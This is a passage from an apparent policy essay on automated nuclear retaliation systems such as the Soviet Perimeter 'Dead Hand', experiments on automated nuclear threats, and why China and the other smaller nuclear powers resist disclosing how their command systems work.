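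Most likely, the witnesses were describing two ways of launching the same rockets. The rockets and the manned post were real, but the leadership rejected the design for a fully automatic trigger. Podvig reports that Soviet documents support this, showing that the command system never operated in automatic mode, so someone in the chain of command would still have had to judge the situation. Podvig considers it unknown how much freedom the crew had.

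Perimeter probably survives in some form, but there is no good public evidence on whether anyone has added AI to it or changed what the crew does. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was spending heavily to modernise the system and keep it on alert. *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, a blog post, translates an Interfax report in which Viktor Yesin, a retired general who had led the missile forces' main staff, discussed Perimeter and its modernisation. In the same interview, Yesin threatened a shift to pre-emptive strikes if the United States put missiles in Europe, so he had a reason to make Russian forces sound formidable.

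### Why Moscow said nothing

Podvig describes a Soviet proposal from the 1980s to switch on the automatic mode during a period of danger and notify the Americans, presumably to discourage a strike on the leadership. Too few leaders supported the idea, and the documents he cites do not seem to give their reasons.

Secrecy may have protected the system, because an American planner who learned of the reserve post and the command rockets would have wanted to destroy them first. The Soviet Union also did not normally explain its command procedures to Washington, even the reassuring parts, such as its emphasis on waiting for explosions before retaliating. Podvig doubts that an explanation would have helped, since Americans were very sceptical when Moscow promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first.

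Perimeter may have been meant to calm the Soviet leaders themselves. A leader who fears that a strike will make retaliation impossible is under pressure to launch as soon as a warning arrives. If the order can still go out after the leader's death, the leader has less reason to hurry and more time to find out whether the warning is false. The system could have this effect even if the Americans knew nothing about it.

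Still, the system lost most of its value as a deterrent because it was secret. President Carter's Directive 59, which the American press discussed, suggested early strikes on Soviet leaders and command posts in a war. Korobushin told his American interviewer in 1992 that such strikes "would have been futile", but this information would have been much more useful to Washington in 1985.

### The arguments for ambiguity and for disclosure

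A government might prefer to leave automatic retaliation as a rumour, neither confirmed nor denied. If an attacker thinks there is some chance of it, a strike on the leadership becomes riskier, and the government never has to defend the idea in public or, if it has no such system, reveal that. Vagueness also hides weak points. An attacker who knew that Perimeter needed a preliminary command would try to strike before the leaders could send it, and one who knew what the sensors measured might find a way to blind them.

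However, a rival who knows only rumours will probably prepare for something worse than the truth. Much American writing about Perimeter describes a doomsday machine, though the evidence for a fully automatic version is poor. RAND, an American research institute, treats a false indication of attack by Perimeter, also called the Dead Hand, as one of three main routes to accidental nuclear war. A government that believes its enemy has such a machine may want its own, or plan to destroy the enemy's early in a war.

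A rival that doesn't know how the system works could also trigger it by accident. Suppose that in a limited war, one nuclear weapon explodes on Russian territory and an American cyberattack happens to cut the links between Moscow and the reserve post. The Americans might not have intended to kill the leaders or start an all-out war, but the crew would see all the signs of decapitation. If the Americans knew that losing contact was one of the system's conditions, they could avoid cutting those links.

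The two arguments are partly about different facts. Deterrence requires the enemy to know that retaliation will follow. It does not require the enemy to know where the rockets are, and it may not even require a machine. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose an attacker thinks a strike on the capital has an 80% chance of preventing any ordinary order to retaliate. An attacker who has never heard of a backup system expects retaliation with a probability of 20%. If the attacker is 95% sure that a working backup exists, and believes its crew would launch nine times in ten, the probability is

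0.20 + 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 88%.

If a machine that never hesitates replaces the crew, it becomes

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.95 = 96%.

Revealing the backup adds 68 percentage points to the probability of retaliation, and removing the people from it adds 8 more. Automation would add more if the attacker expected the crew to refuse. With a crew that would launch only half the time, the probability of retaliation is 58%. But officers who had detected nuclear explosions around them and lost contact with their capital would be in a very different position from Petrov in 1983, who had only a screen to go on. Few attackers would want to count on those officers refusing to launch.

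### The proposal for an American system

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in the online magazine *War on the Rocks* that the United States needed its own dead hand. They later published a sequel saying that the need had grown. They reasoned that hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and underwater drones could leave a president too few minutes to respond, or could cripple the command system before an order went out. In their view, an automated system would ensure retaliation, and an enemy who knew this would not attack.

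Responding quickly and surviving an attack are separate problems. Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions, so it had to survive an attack but did not have to be fast. A system that made up for a lack of warning time would have to act on data from satellites and radars, which have falsely indicated attacks several times. It would therefore lack Perimeter's best safeguard against a false alarm, which was to wait for nuclear explosions.

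*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) covers many of critics' other concerns. A machine can fail, as the flight-control software of Boeing's 737 MAX did in two fatal crashes, and an enemy or a third party might hack it. It can also act too fast for people to intervene, and a nuclear strike cannot be undone. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes, though the market recovered.

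In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, however, the speakers argue that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command but the United States does not. The obvious reason is that American submarines would survive a strike on Washington. They would still need an order, but Blair reports that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, senior American commanders had authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Those are much the same conditions as Perimeter's, with an officer in place of the machinery. Blair wanted to abolish this arrangement too, because it allowed soldiers to start a nuclear strike without civilian leaders' permission.

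The proposal has not become American policy. Shanahan, the retired general who now warns about AI in decision support, publicly ruled out an AI dead hand, and Congress has since declared support for human control. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, think the Pentagon has given nuclear uses of AI lower priority than planning, intelligence and office work.

### Experiments on automated threats

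Perimeter was for retaliation, but a state could also use automation to support aggression. A leader who threatens nuclear war over a small country is hard to believe, because carrying out the threat would probably be suicidal. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that this would not stop a computer. In a game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. Handing the launch decision to a machine might work the same way.

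They tested this in three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. Participants read that in 2030 Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version, humans still decide whether to launch, while in the other, Russian AI will launch automatically when warning systems detect a NATO attack. British and American intelligence agencies confirm in both versions that Putin has given the order, and in the second that the automatic system is on.

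Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, which measured the threat's credibility. They also said whether they would support crossing it, which measured the threat's effectiveness.

| | First public sample | Second public sample | Members of Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date and size | September 2023; 800 | February 2024; about 1,060 | October 2024; 117 |
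| Threats each person read | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Told that a computer, not Putin, makes the final decision | Yes | No | No |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use, automated compared with human | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | No real difference; about 39% for each |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower |
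| Perceived chance of a nuclear accident | About 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first sample, 20% of those who read the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9% of those who read the non-automated threat. But between 42% and 47% still supported crossing it, depending on which threat they read.

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an article for general readers, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write that automated threats were more credible and made people more willing to back down. Only the first sample clearly showed both effects. The second showed the gain in credibility, and the politicians showed the greater willingness to back down. The politicians' result is strange because they became more cautious without thinking a launch more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimates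 for a machine and wanted to avoid the worst outcome, or that an unprecedented automated threat would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and a nine-point change among 117 politicians is only about ten or eleven people.

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the research, also compares these threats with a vaguer Russian warning that does not explicitly mention nuclear weapons. Both explicit threats were more credible and more effective than the vague one. But compared with the vague warning, the automated threat also made the public see Russia as more dangerous, support more military spending and become less willing to give up British nuclear weapons. A state that gained from such a threat in a crisis might therefore face a better-armed opponent afterwards.

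### What the experiments can show about leaders

The participants answered a hypothetical question, presumably in safety and without advisers. They had no power to decide anything, and most MPs are not nuclear specialists. Schwartz and Horowitz cite an analysis of 162 paired experiments which found that elites usually respond to such changes in much the same way as the public. Nuclear weapons may be a partial exception. Logan (2025), in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, argues that the public pays little attention to nuclear weapons and knows little about them, and that this helps explain why its views differ from those of national security elites. The public samples are therefore better evidence of the political pressure on a government than of what its leader would do.

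The experiments also leave out what would be the hardest step in practice, convincing another government that the machine is on. Participants learned this from trusted intelligence agencies. A real government would hear a claim from Moscow, and Putin could say that a computer was in charge while keeping the decision for himself. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that the claim must be at least somewhat believable for the threat to work. They expect belief to depend on what is at stake, the country's technical ability and its leader's appetite for risk, and they think a test of the system or statements in public and private could help. A leader who wanted to benefit from automation would have a reason to reveal a good deal about the command system, but the purpose would be to make a threat believable rather than to reassure, as a confidence-building measure is meant to do.

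Even a real automated retaliation system would leave some human choice, because someone has to build it and switch it on, and might be able to switch it off. The experiments did not test whether a leader would accept the loss of control, and the Soviet record is probably better evidence on this question. Although Soviet leaders greatly feared decapitation, by most indications they rejected the automatic trigger when their engineers offered it.

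### The price of a human-only pledge

A state that can gain from making others think its weapons are automated gives up that gain if it pledges to keep people in charge. A state that wants only to deter attacks, and whose submarines are hard to find, gives up very little. A state that fears for its leaders gives up somewhat more. A state that hopes to frighten others into accepting a conquest might give up the most, though the mixed results among politicians suggest that even this gain is uncertain.

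Giving up some useful ambiguity would make a government's pledge more believable, but the government may find a way to avoid doing so. It can promise human control at a conference and let retired generals talk about the Dead Hand on the news. In its 2026 report, Russia promises that human judgement will play a "decisive role". This promise is consistent with a manned reserve post but does not mention Perimeter. Moscow would give up some of that ambiguity if it explicitly said that Perimeter could not launch without a decision by its crew, and the statement would be more believable as a result.

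Such a pledge need not weaken deterrence much, because it rules out only the last step, in which a machine gives the launch order without the crew. Judging by the illustrative numbers, an attacker who knows about the reserve post and its rockets already has good reason to fear retaliation.

A government could therefore disclose some features of a retaliation system and withhold others. The judgements in the table are inferences from how Perimeter seems to have worked.

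| Feature | Benefit of disclosing it | Danger of disclosing it |
|---|---|---|
| A backup command post exists | Discourages a strike on the leaders | Slight; an enemy will look harder for it |
| A crew must decide before any launch | Calms fears of a launch by faulty software | An enemy may hope that the crew will refuse, or try to deceive it |
| The system is off in peacetime | Calms fears of an accident on an ordinary day | An enemy may try to strike before anyone switches it on |
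| Loss of contact with the leaders is one of the conditions | Gives a rival a reason to leave those links alone in a limited war | An enemy may learn which links to keep open or imitate |
| Sensor thresholds and the exact launch procedure | Little | An enemy could fool or evade the system |
| Locations and codes | None | An enemy could destroy or misuse the system |

The first two disclosures are the best candidates. From them, a rival would learn that killing the leaders would not prevent retaliation and that a broken sensor could not start a war by itself. The third is harder to judge. Korobushin volunteered it to an American in 1992, when relations were good, but disclosing it in a crisis would be riskier. The old Soviet idea of announcing when the system is activated seems worse, because an already frightened opponent might take the announcement for the last step before an attack.

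An outsider could not confirm that the crew had a real choice. A government could hold an exercise for foreign observers, like the one suggested earlier for warning crews, at a training version of the post. The exercise would use invented thresholds and include at least one case in which the right answer was not to launch. It would not prove that the real post worked the same way, but a government that wanted the world to fear its automated system would be unlikely to hold such an exercise.

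## Why states with smaller arsenals resist disclosure

Inviting foreign observers to a command exercise is riskier for a state with five command posts than for one with fifty. Smaller nuclear powers therefore have a good reason to be more secretive than the United States. But this risk justifies secrecy about some facts much more than others, and it does not explain why Russia is secretive or Britain fairly open.

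### The survivability argument

A state can deter a nuclear attack if enough of its weapons, and the communication links that carry orders to them, would survive for it to retaliate. Disclosure can help an attacker find them. Every nuclear power faces this trade-off between transparency and security, but a state with few weapons and links can lose fewer of them before it is unable to retaliate.

An illustrative example shows how much the numbers matter. Suppose a small state can send its launch order over five hidden links, and an attacker has a 50% chance of finding and cutting each one. The order gets through if any link survives, so the attacker's chance of blocking it is

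0.5⁵ = 1 ÷ 32 ≈ 3%.

If the state reveals two of the links and the attacker is then sure to cut them, the chance becomes

0.5³ = 1 ÷ 8 ≈ 13%.

The table shows the same calculation for a state with fifty links and for an attacker whose AI raises the chance of finding each hidden link to 70%.

| | All links hidden | Two links revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Five links, 50% chance of finding each | 3% | 13% |
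| Five links, 70% chance | 17% | 34% |
| Fifty links, 50% chance | 1 in 1,100 trillion | 1 in 280 trillion |
| Fifty links, 70% chance | 1 in 56 million | 1 in 27 million |

If an attacker has a 50% chance of finding each link, revealing two links makes an attack on either state four times as likely to succeed. The attacker's chance of success against the large state is still practically zero, but the danger to the small state rises from slight to serious. The second row also suggests that a small state might become more secretive as its rivals adopt AI, because it can rely less on the links that remain hidden.

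The example assumes that links fail independently. If one program routed orders over all fifty links, an attacker who learned of a flaw in it might block all fifty at once. A large state therefore has almost as much reason as a small one to hide the details of software that its links share.

The argument also applies only to facts that help an attacker. A government can promise that only people will order a launch without revealing where any communications link is.

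### China: intentions before capabilities

China has explained its position more fully than any other state with a smaller arsenal. The State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) argues that openness about intentions and policies now has the most practical value. It calls China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first "the most practical measure of transparency". On this view, a rival that knows China will only retaliate does not need to know how many missiles China has or where they are, though the rival would first have to believe the promise.

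China's national report for the NPT review conference, *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), says that openness should be voluntary and gradual, and that the wrong kind could harm stability. It still discloses a fair amount about command. Only the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party's top military body, can raise the alert level under a nuclear threat, and forces stay at a "moderate" level of alert in normal times. The report also repeats the 2024 statement with the United States on human control, but does not describe the software that supports the commission.

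China also reported that its nuclear weapons had never had a safety or security problem. A government that says this will find it hard to share lessons from a fail-safe review without contradicting itself.

China is selective about what it shows of its nuclear program. In September 2025 it paraded its land-, sea- and air-based nuclear missiles together for the first time. The following March it took ambassadors and other representatives of nearly 20 countries to a nuclear plant in Chongqing that it had abandoned before completion. These events displayed China's strength and past restraint, but not how its current command system works.

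### Equal duties for unequal forces

China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). In its national report, China said it would not be "fair, reasonable, or realistic" to expect it to join three-way disarmament talks at this stage. China applies similar reasoning to openness. The white paper argues that no single set of risk-reduction measures can suit states whose forces, policies and security differ so much. A Chinese representative pointed to the same differences at the review conference in May, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

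China has its own complaint about unequal duties. Together with Russia, it wants American allies without nuclear weapons to report on the role nuclear weapons play in their defence. The allies reply that this would create a third category of state that the NPT does not recognise. According to *Transparency and Accountability* (Mukhatzhanova, 2026), the dispute between China and these allies was the main reason a 2025 meeting could not agree on a decision that included better reporting by the nuclear powers.

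Yet China sometimes accepts equal duties. Its 2009 agreement with Russia, which the two countries extended by ten years in 2020, requires both to announce certain launches, even though Russia's arsenal is several times larger. China has also joined the other four powers in declaring that they do not aim nuclear weapons at one another. Neither commitment requires China to reveal where its forces are, and the first is with a friendly government. China's objection therefore seems to depend on what it would have to disclose and to whom, as well as on the relative size of the two arsenals.

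### Wu Riqiang's account

Wu Riqiang, a professor at Tsinghua University, thinks the deeper cause is historical. His *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (2025), which summarizes a longer article in *International Security*, contrasts China's experience with the Cold War superpowers'. The United States and the Soviet Union each feared that the other might strike first because it expected an attack. Hotlines and launch notices addressed that shared fear. China was much weaker and feared instead that a superpower would threaten it with nuclear weapons, as Wu says the United States did in the 1950s and the Soviet Union did in 1969.

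China came to distrust arms control through talks on banning nuclear tests. In 1963, before China had tested a bomb, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to bring it into a partial ban. When China signed a complete ban in 1996, it had carried out 45 tests and the United States 1,050, so the treaty preserved a large American advantage in experience. Chinese officials concluded that the superpowers wrote rules once they had what they needed. They have therefore traditionally valued secrecy and put building forces that can retaliate ahead of reassuring rivals.

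Drawing on the Cold War and the war in Ukraine, Wu argues that China should adapt this tradition and learn to see the prevention of nuclear war as a shared interest. Unofficial talks have helped before by training Chinese scholars and letting officers from the missile forces watch foreign experts discuss nuclear policy. But in 2019, the Pentagon stopped funding talks that mixed officials and outside experts because the official talks were making no progress.

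### Whether a larger arsenal has changed the argument

Wu reports estimates that China's stockpile grew from about 260 warheads in 2015 to 600 in 2025. China is also building 320 silos for intercontinental missiles, and its submarines reportedly patrol continuously. If China kept its arsenal secret because it was weak, it should now be able to reveal more.

*Transparency and Accountability at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Hartwell and Spilman, 2026) points out that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated their first substantial transparency measures only after their arsenals had become nearly equal in the early 1970s. *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (Rust, 2025) suggests that greater confidence in its forces may make China more willing to take voluntary steps. According to the Arms Control Association, President Trump told Fox News before the Shenzhen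 summit that China would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. That would be closer to bargaining than refusal, but Beijing does not appear to have confirmed his account.

So far, though, the official papers show little change. The white paper and the national report both appeared after the stockpile had reached about 600, and both repeat the old arguments. Wu explains that Chinese planners still worry about the future because the United States is improving its missile defences and its ability to strike nuclear forces. Rust adds that an end to secrecy would not necessarily be good news, since it might accompany a move away from a purely defensive posture.

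The number of warheads may also be the wrong measure of how risky disclosure is. China describes its nuclear command as "highly centralized", and 600 warheads could still depend on a few command posts. If China has not added command posts as it added missiles, revealing how the posts work is nearly as dangerous as it was in 2015. A larger arsenal weakens China's case for hiding its warhead count much more than its case for hiding its command links. Having a small arsenal was never much of a reason to avoid describing what officers do.

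### France and the United Kingdom

A small arsenal is not enough to explain secrecy. Mukhatzhanova finds that France and Britain, despite their small arsenals, are among the more open of the five NPT powers. Both have organised discussions of their draft national reports and support formal sessions where other states could question them. Russia, despite its huge arsenal, sees no need for better reporting. Britain explained in its *Draft report submitted by the United Kingdom* that it was circulating the draft in 2025 to gather comments from governments, academics and campaigners.

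Both countries can publish their warhead totals partly because they keep submarines hidden at sea, and a total does not help an enemy find them. In 2010 Britain disclosed that it had no more than 225 warheads, of which fewer than 160 were operationally available. But in 2021 it raised its ceiling to 260 and stopped publishing the number of operational warheads and deployed missiles. It called the decision to stop publishing these figures an extension of its policy of deliberate ambiguity.

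On 2 March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in the French arsenal and announced that France would no longer publish figures. Chatham House's *Macron’s nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) puts the arsenal at around 290 warheads. Macron said ending publication would "put an end to any speculation", according to European Pravda's *Macron* (2026), but people usually speculate more when a number is withheld. Barone's *More warheads, less transparency* (2026) summarises the more convincing reason he also gave, that adversaries should be less certain of what they face.

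France became less open while ordering an increase in its arsenal, which gives reason to doubt that China will become more open as its forces grow. But France did not withdraw its pledge of human control. The French and British pledges are compatible with their vagueness about nuclear use. Both countries want a potential attacker to be unsure when they would use nuclear weapons and how many they would use, but they gain nothing if the attacker also wonders whether a person would decide.

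### India and Pakistan

Pakistan fears that India, which has much larger conventional forces, might destroy its nuclear weapons before it could use them. The fighting in May 2025 must have strengthened this fear. Perry World House notes that Indian air strikes reached deep into Pakistan. One target, the Nur Khan air base, is close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Pakistan has refused to rule out using nuclear weapons first, and is deliberately unclear about when it would use them.

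India has a no-first-use policy, so its forces must be able to survive an attack by Pakistan or China. Like China, India prefers to disclose policy rather than capability. In January 2003 the government announced that it had approved alternative chains of command for retaliation, but not who belonged to them. This was sensible because it showed enemies that killing the prime minister would not prevent retaliation, without identifying who else could order it.

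India and Pakistan have accepted more binding measures with each other than their secrecy might suggest. Every January since 1992, they have exchanged lists of nuclear installations that neither may attack. The lists cover sites such as reactors and enrichment plants, which are hard to hide anyway, but not missile bases or command posts. A 2007 agreement requires each government to notify the other immediately of a nuclear weapons accident that could spread radioactive fallout or create a risk of nuclear war. That requirement could plausibly cover a software fault that put missiles on alert, although neither government appears to have interpreted it that way.

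This kind of exchange suits two governments that fear pre-emption, because each hears about a dangerous event without learning where the other keeps its weapons. But it depends on prompt reporting, which India did not provide after it accidentally launched a missile in 2022.

### Israel and North Korea

Israeli leaders have said for decades that their country will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East, without saying whether it has any. This policy avoids an open challenge that might push neighbouring states to build their own weapons, and it spares the United States an awkward argument about non-proliferation. Israel therefore cannot pledge human control of its own nuclear weapons, but it could endorse a general rule that no state should let a machine decide to use weapons of mass destruction. It could do so without admitting that it has nuclear weapons, though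 rivals would learn nothing about its own practice.

North Korea publicises its nuclear threats but discloses little about its safeguards. Its 2022 law provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system. The law is best understood as a reply to South Korea's open plans to strike the North's leadership in a war, meant to show that killing Kim Jong Un would not prevent retaliation. In April 2024, state media publicised a drill with a command system called "nuclear trigger" and praised its reliability, but did not explain what role people play in it. North Korea could say that officers would carry out the strike without necessarily weakening deterrence much, as with the Soviet Perimeter system, but it has shown no interest in doing so.

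### A study of the five powers' views on AI

The most systematic comparison of national views, *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023), covers only the five NPT powers. The European Leadership Network commissioned experts outside government to survey writing on the subject from China, France, Russia and Britain, and Saltini researched the American position from public documents. The network then held two workshops. The second brought together participants from all five countries and included two table-top exercises about a crisis in which players believed that an adversary had put AI into its nuclear command or was using AI-enhanced tools.

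| Country | Views on AI in nuclear command | Public information |
|---|---|---|
| China | Analysts see uses in warning and decision support, but think AI too immature for nuclear decisions | Outsiders rely on hints in official texts |
| France | Officials hardly discuss it; they worry that other states will rely on AI too much | Mostly from independent experts |
| Russia | Some analysts want AI throughout military command; they agree that people must have the central role in nuclear decisions | No details on nuclear command |
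| United Kingdom | Officials see value in decision support and promise political control by people | Fairly open about defence, but almost silent on AI in nuclear strategy |
| United States | Officials want earlier warning, faster orders and better targeting, with a human in the loop | The most open of the five |

Saltini found that the five nuclear-weapon states all considered complete automation of nuclear decisions unacceptable, but had no shared idea of what a human in the loop must do. All five also feared that a rival would adopt advanced AI first. France was silent because officials considered the technology immature and because French debate about deterrence is traditionally conservative, so its silence did not necessarily mean it was hiding a programme.

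The study is better evidence of expert debate than of government policy. Its comparison of possible uses of AI cites no official Russian source, and some of the official statements it cites for other countries concern military AI or missile warning in general. The US State Department paid for the study, which may have affected who was willing to take part. The study also predates China's 2024 statement on human control and the much more capable AI models of the past three years.

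Saltini reports that China wants nuclear powers to refrain from using AI to strike one another's strategic forces. Washington mainly asks who makes decisions in China's command system, but Beijing worries more about American software that could find its missiles. An exchange of doctrine that dealt only with human control would answer Washington's question without addressing that worry.

### What each state has accepted

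The table lists the main measures each state has accepted in practice, including some that this section has not discussed.

| State | Statement on human control | Other measures accepted | Main information withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | With the United States, 2024 | No first use; launch notices with Russia; doctrine talks and glossary with the other four NPT powers | Size of its arsenal; details of command |
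| France | With Britain and the United States, 2022 | National reports; doctrine talks; Hague Code | Size of its arsenal, since 2026 |
| United Kingdom | With France and the United States, 2022 | National reports; doctrine talks; Hague Code; ceiling on warheads | Operational numbers, since 2021 |
| India | National speech, 2026 | No first use; lists of installations, test notices, accident notices and a hotline with Pakistan; Hague Code | Size of its arsenal; members of alternative command chains |
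| Pakistan | Blueprint for Action, 2024 | The same four measures with India | Size of its arsenal; conditions for use |
| Israel | None | None that would acknowledge an arsenal | Whether it has one |
| North Korea | None | Notice to Japan of some satellite launches | Size of its arsenal; role of people in retaliation |

Most of these measures concern policies or events. None requires a state to show another how its warning or command software works.

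### Replies to the case for secrecy

Secrecy meant to protect a smaller arsenal can increase the threat to it. Wu reports that American strategists are discussing whether to deploy more warheads to target China's new silos. They can see the silos in satellite images but don't know how large an arsenal China intends to build, so they plan for a large one. More American warheads would in turn give Chinese planners more to worry about. AI can add to this cycle because, as Su and colleagues warn, a state that doubts its forces would survive an attack may automate more of its command system.

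Openness does not always calm a rival. In 2010 the United States disclosed that it had 5,113 warheads, but China continued its build-up. An accurate account of a powerful force can alarm a rival as much as a rumour can. Wu therefore asks the United States for restraint rather than more information.

Another reply is that states can disclose principles without technical details. Saltini proposes that the five powers include their plans for managing AI risks in their national NPT reports. China already uses these reports to explain who can raise its alert level, so it could add that an officer must judge every warning before forces move. This would reveal none of the five links in the example.

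Even agreeing to a principle can be riskier for a smaller nuclear power than for a larger one. The United States can easily promise that officers will see readings from two independent kinds of sensor. A state without warning satellites would have to refuse or break that promise, and either could reveal a gap in its defences. Smaller powers should therefore start by disclosing who makes each decision and leave out the sensors that inform it.

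Governments could also stage disclosure according to the size of their forces. All nine nuclear-armed states might begin by stating which decisions only people make, with Israel supporting this as a general rule. The United States and Russia would then explain how they test warning software and conduct fail-safe reviews. China, France and Britain would follow once they had seen what this involved, and India and Pakistan could exchange the same information with each other first. No state would have to reveal the number or location of its command links at any stage.

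If the larger powers disclose first, a smaller power could accept their information and then refuse to disclose its own. Agreeing on dates in advance would make a refusal conspicuous but would not prevent it. Russia might also refuse to go first, since it resists even improvements to national reports. American legislators would then ask why the United States should be open alone.

Beijing would find an offer of restraint more attractive, but Washington would have to give up more to make it. Wu wants the United States to limit its missile defences and strike forces, and to accept that each country can destroy the other. American policy is moving the other way, with a new missile defence programme called Golden Dome. It might be easier to agree on a smaller bargain in which the United States would promise not to use AI to track China's missile submarines in peacetime, and China would explain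 how its officers review a warning. Neither country could easily check whether the other had done its part. The American promise would also be hard to keep, because the navy would want to use the same software to find submarines that carry only conventional weapons.
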